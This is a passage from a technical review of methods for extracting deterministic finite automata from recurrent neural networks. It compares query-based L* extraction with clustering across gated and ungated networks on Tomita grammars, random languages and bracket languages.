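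The method splits a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that puts a boundary (here a curved one) as far as possible from the points on either side. Each split adds one region, and the comparison then restarts. Extraction ends when no conflicts remain or time runs out, in which case the method returns the latest L* automaton.

Grammar 5 shows how the procedure works and how it can fail. L* first proposes the two-state automaton described earlier, which wrongly accepts 10, and the partition has a single region. The empty string and the string 0 both lead to that region but to different L* states. Like the L* automaton, the network accepts the empty string and rejects 0, so the method splits the region. Suppose the new boundary puts the hidden states after 0, 1 and 01 on one side and the one after 00 on the other. The comparison explores each region only from the first hidden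 state that entered it, so it never checks what happens after a 1. It finds no conflict, and the method accepts the wrong automaton.

Weiss and colleagues used two safeguards against stopping this early. The first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, giving up to 1,024 regions. If this separates the hidden states after 0 and 1, the comparison continues and finds the counterexample 10. They also tested a few extra strings before accepting an automaton. When they removed both safeguards in an extended version of the paper (2024), the method usually accepted its first automaton, and average fidelity on strings of 100 symbols was only 0.54 to 0.74.

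The first split may matter more than the later refinements. On poorly trained networks, the final partitions averaged between 1,029 and 1,035 regions, so nearly all of them came from the first split.

A bad partition can make the method stop too soon, but it cannot add unnecessary states as it can in clustering, because L* adds a state only when the network's outputs for particular strings require one. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

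### Results on small languages

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 neurons per layer on each of the seven Tomita grammars. Their method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under 2 seconds, including the networks trained on grammars 5 and 6, on which clustering had failed for GRUs of similar size.

The extended version repeated the test with single-layer GRUs of 50 neurons, and each extraction took under a second. The GRU for grammar 6 reached only 78% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, so the group retrained it with different settings until its accuracy was perfect. Neither version tested LSTMs on the Tomita grammars.

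The 2018 paper also used 54 random languages whose minimal DFAs had 5 or 10 states, over alphabets of 3 or 5 symbols. The group trained LSTMs on half the languages and GRUs on the other half, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. They recovered the target language exactly in 36 cases. They didn't split this result by architecture, but 18 of the 27 automata from LSTMs and 18 of the 27 from GRUs had the same number of states as the target, also 36 in total. For ten of these 36 automata, time ran out before the method confirmed the result.

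Sixteen of the other 18 automata had too many states. One, extracted from a GRU trained on a ten-state language, had 155. These automata still agreed very closely with their networks, and the extra states probably reflect the networks' small errors. Automata with too few states were rarer, but for one LSTM the method accepted a two-state automaton when the target had five states.

### K-means on the same networks

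The extended version gives a more direct test of whether clustering is at fault, because Weiss and colleagues applied both methods to the same 180 networks. They generated 30 random languages and trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on each, with 50, 100 or 500 neurons per layer. For k-means, they sampled 5,000 hidden states from each network, tried $K$ from 1 to 31 in steps of 5, and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network.

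The table gives fidelity on strings of 100 symbols. Each range covers the averages for the three network sizes.

| Target language | LSTM, queries | LSTM, k-means | GRU, queries | GRU, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 3 symbols | 1.00 | 0.81–0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 states, 5 symbols | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 states, 3 symbols | 0.88–1.00 | 0.65–0.89 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.84–0.99 |

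Queries did at least as well as k-means in every comparison, which supports the view that the extraction method matters. But on GRUs trained on five-state languages, k-means was about as good as queries, so neither clustering nor the GRU is always a problem. K-means did clearly worse on LSTMs, even when they had learned the language perfectly.

Weiss and colleagues called this difference curious and left it unexplained. They had joined each LSTM's hidden state and cell state into one vector, so a lack of cell-state information does not explain why k-means failed. Including the cell state may even have made clustering harder, because a few cells that drift or count could dominate the distances that k-means uses.

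Dividing the state space with a grid worked on some of the LSTMs where k-means failed. Weiss and colleagues split every dimension at 0, so that each region held the states with the same pattern of positive and negative values. For the smallest networks trained on five-state languages with three symbols, the resulting automata agreed with both LSTMs and GRUs on practically every test string, and averaged about 17,000 states for LSTMs and 21,000 for GRUs. These LSTMs therefore kept different automaton states apart, but k-means could not find a small number of regions that did so.

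These results do not show that k-means would succeed on grammars 5 and 6. In those grammars, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. If each transition in a five-state automaton is chosen at random, a given symbol has this property about 4% of the time, and all three symbols have it in about 1 automaton in 18,000. The random languages were therefore probably easier in this respect.

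The group also trained these networks to give the right answer after every symbol, not just at the end of the string, and used strings of up to 100 symbols. Both choices may have made the hidden states easier to cluster.

### Random sampling and nested brackets

The comparison with a partition was unnecessary for the Tomita grammars. Weiss and colleagues also ran L* with equivalence queries that tested up to 1,000 random strings, and this gave the correct automaton for all seven grammars in about 10 seconds each.

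If an automaton disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of random strings, the chance that $m$ independent samples all miss the disagreement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With 1,000 samples, the chance of finding no error is about 1 in 23,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, but 37% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. Random sampling therefore finds common errors easily and often misses rare ones. A wrong automaton for grammar 5 can be easy to detect because the grammar's sensitivity to small changes, which makes it hard to learn, also makes errors very common. The two-state automaton from the earlier example accepts about a third of long odd-length strings, although the grammar accepts none of them.

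In a bachelor's thesis, *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, Zuurmond (2024) likewise used only random samples to answer equivalence queries about LSTMs. The method learned regular languages accurately but struggled with context-free languages.

Balanced brackets show where the partition helps. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of brackets and lowercase letters, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Random strings over these 28 symbols hardly ever contain balanced, nested brackets. In 400 seconds, the methods reached these depths:

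| Method | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L* with a refined partition | 8 | 8 |
| L* with random sampling | 2 | 3 |
| K-means, up to 100 clusters | roughly 3 | roughly 3 |

The k-means automata also accepted some unbalanced strings. With the refined partition, nearly every counterexample was a string nested one level deeper, and L* then extended its automaton to that depth. The method found each counterexample for the LSTM within 14 seconds, while the random sampler needed 231 seconds to find its third.

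The GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, but the method eventually found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next automaton no longer represented balanced brackets to any fixed depth.

### What success with queries can prove

If a network classifies every string correctly, it answers every membership query correctly. Given enough counterexamples, L* then finds the minimal DFA for the target language, whichever network answered the queries. Successful extraction with queries therefore shows that a network has learned the language, but not that its hidden states form neat clusters.

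A GRU can learn grammars 5 and 6 well enough to give correct automata, so the 2018 failures don't mean that extraction from gated networks must fail on these grammars. But Weiss and colleagues didn't apply their query method to the networks that Wang and colleagues had trained, so we can't tell whether it would have succeeded on them.

They also selected networks that had learned well. In 2018, they used only networks with perfect accuracy on their training strings and at least 99.9% on a separate set of strings of up to 28 symbols. This makes sense for a test of extraction, but it leaves out cases where one kind of network might be harder to train.

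The experiments included no Elman or second-order networks, so they show that extraction from gated networks is possible, but not that it is as easy as from other networks. In the extended version, query extraction took between 4% and 74% longer from LSTMs than from GRUs across all nine combinations of network size and language size. Part of this difference may come from the extra computation that an LSTM needs for each string.

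### Networks that only appeared perfect

Queries worked much less well when a network had learned a language slightly different from its target. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method soon found that the network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state automaton, but its agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance. The next refinement timed out. K-means did no better, giving an automaton that rejected every string.

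An extracted automaton can be large because it accurately copies a network's complicated behaviour. Another LSTM was trained on a language in which the digits 1 to 5 had to appear in order, with letters allowed anywhere. L* produced the correct automaton, which needs only seven states, after 9.5 seconds. The method found 85 seconds later that the network wrongly accepted aca11. The final automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all training strings and at least 99.9% of random strings. A GRU trained on simple lists gave an automaton with 441 states that agreed with it on every string tested.

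*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) makes the related point that even a network that generalises well on a regular language may not compute a regular language. L* could then keep finding counterexamples without reaching a final automaton.

### Simpler partitions and better tests

Later researchers changed how the method looks for counterexamples. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replaced the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$. A hidden state $x$ belongs to one region or the other depending on the sign of

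$$(h_2-h_1)\cdot\left(x-\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right).$$

Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 16 neurons on the seven Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages. The extracted automaton agreed completely with the network for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. All six failures involved networks that had not learned their language perfectly, so the small difference between LSTMs and GRUs may come from training rather than extraction.

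Flat boundaries were significantly faster than support vector machines for both architectures. Starting from k-means clusters reduced the number of later splits but did not save time overall. The fidelity test used strings of up to 15 symbols, or 10 for larger alphabets, the same range in which the method searched for counterexamples. It therefore provides little evidence about fidelity on longer strings.

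Grammar 5 was again hard to learn. The LSTM and the GRU each classified only 83% of strings correctly, and only half of the strings they accepted belonged to the language. A network that accepted every string of even length would get exactly these scores. The extracted automata had four states, like the correct one, and agreed fully with their networks, including on the strings the networks misclassified.

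Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), combined query learning with conformance testing, without using the network's hidden states. Conformance testing uses the proposed automaton to choose strings likely to expose an error. A typical test string leads the automaton to a known state, adds a few arbitrary symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes between states.

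A conformance test can need far less searching than random sampling. Suppose the proposed automaton handles brackets only to depth 2. A random string of six symbols from the 28-symbol alphabet has a probability of about 1 in 480 million of being ((())). A conformance test can instead start with (( to reach depth 2, try each of the 784 possible pairs of symbols, and finish with )) to close the two open brackets. One of those pairs is (), which gives the counterexample ((())).

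The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L* with another query learner, KV, which needs one round for each state of the final DFA. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing. But one can usefully stop KV early when no finite automaton can match the network, as when the network counts brackets.

### Extraction from recorded runs

An extraction method can also use hidden states without k-means or new queries to the network. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, arrange recorded runs of a network in a tree, with one node for each prefix. Each node stores a range of values for every neuron. The algorithm then merges nodes whose hidden states point in similar directions, but never merges an accepting node with a rejecting one. This is a form of state merging in which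 the number of states depends on a similarity threshold and need not be fixed in advance.

The result is a lattice automaton, whose transitions can be labelled with ranges of numbers instead of single symbols. One transition can cover every number between 0 and 10, for which an ordinary DFA would need infinitely many transitions. Slimi and colleagues reported 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars and on seven similar languages over real numbers. The automata for grammars 5 and 6 had four and three states respectively, the same as the minimal DFAs.

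Slimi and colleagues describe only Elman networks and give no results for LSTMs or GRUs. If they also used Elman networks in their experiments, then they succeeded on the two grammars for which k-means got no correct automaton from Elman networks in 2018. That would support the view that the clustering method was at fault, but only for networks without gates.

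## Whether later comparisons find the same gap

Three later studies compared several kinds of recurrent network on the same languages, and their rankings differ from the 2018 one and from each other. Second-order networks did best again in the only one of the three that included them. GRUs, which gave no correct automaton for the hardest grammars in 2018, came last in one test and first in another. None of the three found Elman networks generally easier to extract from than gated networks.

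### How many clusters each network needs

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, varied the number of gates from none to three. Between the Elman network, which has no gates, and the GRU and LSTM, which have two and three, they placed the minimal gated unit, or MGU, which has one:

$$f_t=\sigma(U_fx_t+W_fh_{t-1}),\qquad \tilde h_t=\tanh\big(U_hx_t+W_h(f_t\odot h_{t-1})\big),$$
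$$h_t=(1-f_t)\odot h_{t-1}+f_t\odot\tilde h_t.$$

The MGU's single gate $f_t$ replaces both gates of a GRU. When it is near 0, the neuron keeps its old value, and when it is near 1, the neuron behaves like one in a tanh Elman network. An MGU can therefore compute parity with a single neuron in the same way as a GRU.

All the networks had three layers and ten neurons per layer. In the first task, "0110", they read strings of four symbols and had to accept only 0110. In the second, "000", they read strings of 5 to 20 symbols and had to reject only those containing 000. This is the language of Tomita grammar 4.

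Hou and Zhou ran k-means with more and more clusters and noted when the extracted automaton first reached a set accuracy, which was 100% for "0110" and 70% for "000". They stopped at 64 clusters for the first task and 200 for the second, and counted a failure on the second as 201. They trained five networks of each type per task. The trials below are in increasing order:

| Network | Gates | "0110": average | "0110": trials | "000": average | "000": trials |
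|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 0 | 11 | 5, 6, 9, 13, 22 | 72.2 | 28, 28, 41, 84, 180 |
| MGU | 1 | 6 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 13.6 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 38 |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 7, 8, 8, 9, 25 | 159.4 | 85, 109, three failures |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 9, 12, 13, 17, 22 | 31.8 | 19, 20, 22, 26, 72 |

A DFA that accepts only 0110 needs six states. Hou and Zhou added the start state separately, so five clusters were enough. Two MGUs and one Elman network needed no more than five.

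They concluded that a recurrent network should have gates, but as few as possible. The MGU's results fit this, since it needed the fewest clusters, or tied for the fewest, in nine of the ten trials. The other networks don't follow the rule. The GRU has fewer gates than the LSTM and needed fewer clusters on "0110", but on "000" it needed about five times as many. That reversal is unlikely to be an accident, because in the five trials on "000" every GRU needed more clusters than every LSTM, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

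The ranking of the Elman network and the GRU on "0110" is much less certain. The five GRU values average 11.4, not the printed 11.2, and one trial with 25 clusters accounts for much of that average. The median is 8 for the GRU and 9 for the Elman network.

The results for "000" may also have more to do with learning than with extraction. None of the networks learned this task perfectly, and 70% is a low threshold. If the lengths and symbols were uniformly random, an automaton that accepted every string of up to nine symbols and rejected all longer ones would score about 66%. Wang and colleagues had extracted automata with close to 100% accuracy from GRUs for the same grammar, using at most 15 clusters. So the 159 clusters probably reflect how these GRUs were trained and recorded.

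Hou and Zhou's plots start from vectors of ten numbers, which suggests that they recorded only one of the three layers. If so, the clusters leave out most of each network's memory, and even an Elman network's next recorded state depends on more than its current recorded state and the next symbol.

Their second clustering method shows how much such choices matter. It adds coordinates to each hidden state that identify the string it came from and its position in that string. On "0110", this barely changed the average for the MGU (6) or the Elman network (10.6), but raised it to 19.6 for the GRU and 25.2 for the LSTM. One GRU and one LSTM never reached 100%, even with 64 clusters.

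The extra coordinates are a likely cause. The 16 strings have only 30 different prefixes, so each network has at most 30 different hidden states, and ordinary k-means could give each its own cluster. The second method turns the same prefix in two strings into two distant points, and may put them into different clusters. The automaton can then follow only one of them. Changing only the clustering method took the GRU from the same number of clusters as the Elman network to nearly twice as many.

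### How cleanly the clusters match automaton states

In 2024, Muškardin and colleagues studied clustering on a much larger scale, using 59 regular languages. These included Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 7, a model of a messaging server, 30 random DFAs and 24 random Moore machines (automata that give an output in every state). The largest had 12 states.

For each language, they trained tanh and ReLU Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs in three sizes, twice each, for a total of 1,416 networks. They kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of the validation strings correctly. Each network then read about 2,000 strings, producing about 10,000 different hidden states for clustering.

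Instead of extracting an automaton from every network, they measured how well the clusters matched the states of the minimal DFA. They ran the DFA alongside the network and labelled each hidden state with the DFA state that the same prefix reached. If cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ hidden states, of which $n_{q,k}$ have the label $q$, its ambiguity is

$$\mathrm{amb}(k)=-\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k}\log_{|Q|}\frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k}.$$

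A cluster's ambiguity is the entropy of its labels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if every DFA state is equally common. The weighted ambiguity of a clustering is the average ambiguity of its clusters, weighted by their size.

On long random strings, for example, the two-neuron Elman network for parity spends a quarter of its time at A, half at B and a quarter at C. A and C stand for Even and B for Odd. With $K=3$, each place has its own cluster and the ambiguity is 0. With $K=2$, k-means may put A and B in the same cluster. One third of that cluster is then Even and two thirds Odd, so its ambiguity is 0.918. Since it contains three quarters of all hidden states, the weighted ambiguity is 0.689.

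In a perfect clustering, one with zero ambiguity, all the hidden states in a cluster move to clusters that stand for the same DFA state when the network reads a given symbol, so the majority rule can't choose a wrong target. If the network makes no mistakes and the sample covers every transition, the extracted automaton must be correct. But it can also be correct when the ambiguity is slightly above zero, because the majority rule discards a few stray vectors. The share of perfect clusterings is therefore a stricter measure than the success rate that Wang and colleagues used.

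The score has one obvious weakness: it falls as the number of clusters rises, and it would be 0 if every hidden state had its own cluster. The best method by this measure, a version of mean shift (which looks for dense regions and chooses the number of clusters itself), gave 1,331 perfect clusterings out of 1,350, but with 391 clusters on average for languages of at most 12 states. K-means allows a fairer comparison because the number of clusters is fixed. With $n$ for the number of states in the minimal DFA, its results were:

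| Clusters | Perfect clusterings (of 1,350) | Share | Average weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 49 | 4% | 0.395 |
| $2n$ | 209 | 15% | 0.200 |
| $4n$ | 432 | 32% | 0.068 |
| $6n$ | 629 | 47% | 0.032 |
| $8n$ | 783 | 58% | 0.018 |

Overlapping states did not cause most of the failures with few clusters. Muškardin and colleagues also trained logistic regression, which divides the space with flat boundaries, on the DFA labels, and it separated the states perfectly in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks. Flat boundaries around only $n$ regions were enough for 91% of the networks, but k-means, which doesn't use the labels, found such regions for only 4%.

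GRUs gave the least ambiguous clusters of the four network types, whichever method Muškardin and colleagues used. With $8n$ clusters, k-means was perfect for at least three quarters of the GRUs, so it was perfect for at most about 52% of the other three types combined. ReLU Elman networks did worst, even with logistic regression. LSTMs and tanh Elman networks fell in between.

Muškardin and colleagues also tested how often two linear classifiers could both separate a GRU's states perfectly. They report 88% of the GRUs in the text, but a figure caption gives 278 out of 346, which is 80%. Either figure counts against the suggestion that gates generally arrange states so that no simple boundary can separate them.

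Part of the GRUs' lead may come from better learning. Only 8 of the 354 GRUs (2%) fell below the 80% accuracy limit, compared with 58 of the 1,062 other networks (5%), and among the networks that passed, higher accuracy went with lower ambiguity (a correlation of −0.80). The GRUs also had about three times as many weights as Elman networks with the same number of neurons. The number of weights can't be the whole reason, since the LSTMs had even more and did worse than the GRUs.

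The poor result for ReLU is less surprising. As Muškardin and colleagues point out, ReLU values have no upper limit, while tanh values can collect near −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues left ReLU out of the 2018 comparison for a similar reason. The ReLU result is therefore weak evidence about ungated networks in general, and the tanh Elman network is a better comparison for the GRU.

Weiss and colleagues had also found that k-means worked better on GRUs than on LSTMs. Neither group found that gated networks as a class are hard to cluster.

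These experiments differ from the 2018 comparison in ways that could explain the GRU's success. For grammar 5, Muškardin and colleagues used layers of 8 or 12 neurons, while the GRUs in 2018 had about 99, which leaves much more room for irrelevant variation. Grammar 6, whose automaton has no symbol that merges two states, was not among the 59 languages, and few of the random automata are likely to be hard in the same way.

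The type of language made a larger difference than the type of network. Muškardin and colleagues trained another 600 networks on 15 context-free languages, such as nested brackets. Since no finite automaton recognises these languages exactly, they compared the clusters with parts of a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack for memory. All 600 networks had an accuracy above 80%, but k-means with $8n$ clusters gave only 10 to 16 perfect clusterings, depending on how much of the stack they considered. More accurate networks didn't have cleaner clusters here (the correlation was −0.01).

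### Second-order networks against gated networks

Neither study included second-order networks, which had done best in 2018. Dave, Giles and colleagues did include them in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), along with MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. They trained the networks on the seven Tomita grammars and on four bracket languages with 2, 3, 6 and 8 kinds of bracket.

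The abstract gives the number of networks as 3,600 and the main text as 3,200. The experiments on each language use 200 networks, one for each combination of four types, five sizes and ten random starting points. The main text counts only two bracket languages although the results cover four, so the two missing languages would account for the difference of 400 networks.

The networks were small. For the Tomita grammars, they had one to five times as many neurons as the minimal DFA has states. Dave and colleagues matched the networks by number of neurons, not weights, but on these grammars this gave the second-order networks no great advantage. At the largest size for grammar 5, the second-order networks had 1,641 weights and biases, compared with 1,581 for the GRU, 2,101 for the LSTM and 581 for the MI-RNN. On the bracket languages the difference could be much greater. With 8 kinds of bracket,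 the largest second-order networks had 30,481 weights and biases, compared with 7,361 for the GRU and 9,801 for the LSTM.

They extracted automata with L* and with two clustering methods, k-means and self-organising maps. Self-organising maps place cluster centres on a grid and move neighbouring centres together. For each network and clustering method, they extracted five automata with increasingly many states and kept the one that did best on a validation set. They measured stability by the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten starting points.

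On the Tomita grammars, the automata from second-order networks were the most consistent. But on grammar 6, the networks themselves already differed in the same way before any extraction. The standard deviation of their accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols was:

| Network | Standard deviation on grammar 6 |
|---|---|
| Second-order | 0 |
| LSTM | 15.81 |
| GRU | 23.85 |
| MI-RNN | 26.35 |

These numbers suggest that each network either learned the grammar or failed completely. Nine networks scoring 100% and one scoring 50% would give a standard deviation of 15.81, exactly the LSTM's figure. Five at each score would give 26.35, exactly the MI-RNN's, and three failures in ten would give 24.15, close to the GRU's. Swapping the numbers of successes and failures leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it doesn't show which were more common. No method can reliably extract the correct automaton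 from a network that is right only half the time, so these results do not show that gates make extraction harder, though they do suggest that second-order networks learn grammar 6 more dependably.

*DeepDFA* (2024) reports similar results for LSTMs and GRUs. L* extracted a perfect automaton for grammar 5 from a two-layer GRU that was not quite perfect. But none of the networks fully learned grammar 6, and the automata extracted for it had at least 42 states instead of three. Weiss and colleagues had extracted the correct automaton for grammar 6 from a GRU of the same size, but they had selected networks that made no mistakes on their training strings.

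L* also produced some very large automata in Dave and colleagues' experiments. For grammar 5, whose minimal DFA has four states, the largest automaton across the ten starting points had more than 200 states for LSTMs, GRUs and second-order networks, and about 150 for MI-RNNs. Since L* adds no unnecessary states, at least one network of each type must have misclassified some strings. Clustering smoothed out such errors and usually gave automata with fewer than ten states and about the same accuracy on the test strings.

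The bracket languages provide better evidence of a gap in extraction itself. Clustering gave more accurate automata from second-order networks than from GRUs over most of the range of sizes. The standard deviation of the automata's accuracy was between 0.5% and 3% for second-order networks, whichever extraction method Dave and colleagues used. With clustering, it was 7% to 17% for LSTMs and GRUs. With L*, many automata from these two networks did worse than guessing. Poor learning can't explain these results, because the GRUs were the most accurate networks on these languages.

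However, no finite automaton recognises balanced brackets of unlimited depth, and the better a network handles deep nesting, the less well a small automaton will copy it. The GRU's automata may have been worse partly because the GRU was better. The second-order networks also had more weights than the GRUs at the larger sizes, which may have helped. The result shows that an accurate network can be hard to replace with an automaton, but it may not hold for regular languages, where a small and exact automaton exists.

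### The four comparisons side by side

| Study | Networks | Languages | Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Elman, second-order, MI-RNN, GRU, LSTM | 7 Tomita grammars | k-means, $K$ from 3 to 15 | second-order | Elman, GRU and LSTM, with no correct automaton for grammars 5 and 6 |
| Hou and Zhou | Elman, MGU, GRU, LSTM | "0110" and "000" | fewest k-means clusters that reach a set accuracy | MGU | LSTM on "0110", GRU on "000" |
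| Muškardin and colleagues | tanh Elman, ReLU Elman, GRU, LSTM | 59 regular, 15 context-free | ambiguity of clusters from k-means and other methods | GRU | ReLU Elman |
| Dave and colleagues | second-order, MI-RNN, GRU, LSTM | 7 Tomita grammars, 4 bracket languages | k-means, self-organising maps and L* | second-order | varies with the language and method |

Second-order networks did best in both studies that tested them. This is the most consistent finding in the table, but the research groups overlapped. C. Lee Giles, who developed extraction from second-order networks in the early 1990s, worked on both studies.

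Three of the studies compare Elman networks with gated ones. In the 2018 study, Elman networks did as badly as LSTMs and GRUs on the hardest grammars. In Muškardin and colleagues' tests, they gave more ambiguous clusters than GRUs. In Hou and Zhou's tests, they needed more clusters on average than the MGU on both tasks. Some of Hou and Zhou's averages favour Elman networks, which needed fewer clusters than the GRU on both tasks, though only just on "0110", and fewer than the LSTM on "0110".

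The GRU's rank varies between studies. The studies differ in network size, training data, number of clusters and scoring, and any of these could have affected its rank. The easiest difference to examine between the 2018 comparison and the later work on clustering is the number of clusters.

### Whether fifteen clusters were too few

Wang and colleagues never used more than 15 clusters, and Muškardin and colleagues found that k-means usually needs many more clusters than the minimal DFA has states. The GRUs, LSTMs and Elman networks of 2018 may therefore have had tidy clusters for grammars 5 and 6, but more than 15 of them.

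This is possible for grammar 5, because $4n$ is 16, one more than the limit. Muškardin and colleagues used exactly 16 clusters to extract an automaton for this grammar. It was correct but had more states than necessary, and minimisation would reduce it to four.

The explanation works less well for grammar 6, where $4n$ is only 12 and the limit of 15 clusters equals $5n$. In the later experiments, k-means was perfect for 32% of all networks at $4n$ and for 47% at $6n$. Suppose each of the ten GRUs trained on grammar 6 in 2018 had a 32% chance of giving a correct automaton at some value of $K$ up to 15. The probability that all ten would fail is then

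$$(1-0.32)^{10}\approx 0.02.$$

The ten LSTMs and both versions of the Elman network also failed. The limit on $K$ could explain all these failures only if the networks used unusually many clusters for this grammar. That is possible, because they were much larger than the networks of Muškardin and colleagues and the grammar is harder than most. A higher limit might then have allowed extraction, but the networks' states would still have been less neatly clustered than those of the second-order networks, which gave correct automata under the original limit.

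Wang and colleagues also found that raising $K$ towards 15 did not improve the accuracy for these three types of network. This seems to count against the limit as the cause, because accuracy should improve somewhat as $K$ approaches the necessary number. But accuracy on these grammars can rise suddenly, as it did for grammar 5 during training in the group's 2017 study, so it could still rise at 16 or 20 clusters.

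Repeating the 2018 extraction with $8n$ clusters (32 for grammar 5 and 24 for grammar 6) would show whether the limit on clusters mattered. If GRUs and LSTMs then gave correct automata, the 2018 result would reflect a difference in how many clusters the networks need. If they still failed, the cause would have to be something else, such as overlapping states, irrelevant variation or imperfect learning.

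### Elman networks in 2025 and 2026

Two more recent studies extracted good automata from Elman networks but did not test gated networks on the same data. In the 2025 experiments of Slimi and colleagues, the network for grammar 6 had learned the grammar almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 99.89%, while many of the gated networks in the other studies had not learned theirs as well. Good training, as well as merging states instead of using k-means, could explain why Slimi and colleagues succeeded where the 2018 comparison failed.

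In 2026, Ginn and colleagues moved from small test languages to real data. They extracted transducers, which are automata that write output as they read, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They allowed k-means at least 50 clusters and chose the number that worked best on held-out data. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer inflected 86.5% of the test words correctly, the same as one built by human experts, but it had 280 states compared with 30. So using many clusters didn't prevent the transducer from being accurate, though it made it harder to read.

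Ginn and colleagues cite both the 2018 comparison and Hou and Zhou as evidence that gated networks are harder to extract automata from. But in Hou and Zhou's experiments, the MGU, a gated network, needed the fewest clusters on both tasks.

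## What the scores of an extracted automaton measure

These comparisons disagree partly because the researchers scored their automata differently. In 2018, Wang and colleagues averaged over 130 automata for each type of network and grammar. Hou and Zhou looked for the fewest clusters that reached a set accuracy, and Weiss and colleagues kept the best k-means automaton from each network and measured its fidelity. The same networks can show a large gap under one rule and none under another.

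### Right about the language or right about the network

Suppose a network trained on parity accepts only strings with no 1s or exactly two 1s. It classifies every string of up to three symbols correctly, and its first mistake is to reject 1111. Here is how three automata score on all strings of length 4 and all strings of length 8:

| Automaton | States | Accuracy, length 4 | Fidelity, length 4 | Accuracy, length 8 | Fidelity, length 8 |
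|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 2 | 100% | 93.8% | 100% | 61.3% |
| accepts no 1s or two 1s | 4 | 93.8% | 100% | 61.3% | 100% |
| rejects everything | 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 50% | 88.7% |

The parity automaton classifies every string correctly but doesn't always agree with the network. The four-state automaton always agrees with the network, so it repeats the network's errors. At length 8 the network accepts only 29 of the 256 strings, so even an automaton that rejects every string agrees with it more often than the parity automaton does.

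The two scores constrain each other. If $N$ is the network's accuracy, $A$ the automaton's accuracy and $F$ its fidelity, all measured on the same strings, then

$$N + A - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |N - A|.$$

When the network makes no mistakes, both limits equal $A$, so accuracy and fidelity are the same. If the automaton is 5 percentage points more accurate than the network, its fidelity can't exceed 95%. In 2004, Zhou called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. If extracted rules are more accurate than the network, making them more faithful means copying the network's mistakes.

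Hou and Zhou thought the dilemma did not affect their own automata. They argued that an automaton loses information when it drops the less frequent transitions, so it can't be more accurate than its network. That isn't true in general, because Omlin and Giles's automata misclassified 0.02% of long strings while their networks misclassified 4.59%. The fidelity in that case was between 95.39% and 95.43%.

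The 2017 study by Wang and colleagues contains a more extreme case. After 40 to 70 passes through the training data for grammar 4, their second-order network classified all the short test strings correctly but less than 1% of the 200-symbol strings. The extracted automaton classified all the long strings correctly, so its fidelity to the network on those strings was below 1%.

The choice of score can also change which network comes out ahead. Hou and Zhou trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and extracted automata with two clusters. The averages over five networks of each type, using ordinary k-means, were:

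| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Elman | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

The automata from Elman networks were clearly the least accurate, but their fidelity was slightly higher than that of the automata from GRUs. The Elman networks had learned the task poorly, but two-state automata reproduced their outputs about as well as those of the other networks. With only 200 test reviews, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences in fidelity could be due to chance.

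Accuracy is enough if someone trains a network only to obtain an automaton. Fidelity is the better score for finding out whether gates make extraction harder, because accuracy also depends on how well each network learned.

### What a constant answer scores

An automaton that rejects everything can have a very high accuracy if the language contains few strings. The table gives its accuracy on all strings of the lengths that Wang and colleagues used in 2018:

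| Grammar | String lengths | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–14 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 2–14 | 99.98% |
| 3 | 4–12 | 73% or 77% |
| 4 | 3–12 | 54.4% |
| 5 | 4–12 | 66.6% |
| 6 | 3–12 | 66.7% |
| 7 | 1–16 | 97.5% |

Only 7 of the 32,764 strings belong to the language of grammar 2, for example. Grammar 3 has two values because Wang and colleagues' wording restricts only the run of 0s directly after an odd run of 1s, while the wider definition restricts every later run of 0s.

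These figures apply if the test strings had the same proportions as the full set. Wang and colleagues wrote that they repeated accepted strings for training on grammars 1, 2 and 7, but mentioned no such step for testing. The test set also seems to have been unbalanced because many automata for grammar 7 had an accuracy of 10% or less. An automaton that accepts everything would score 2.5% on the full set but 50% on a balanced one.

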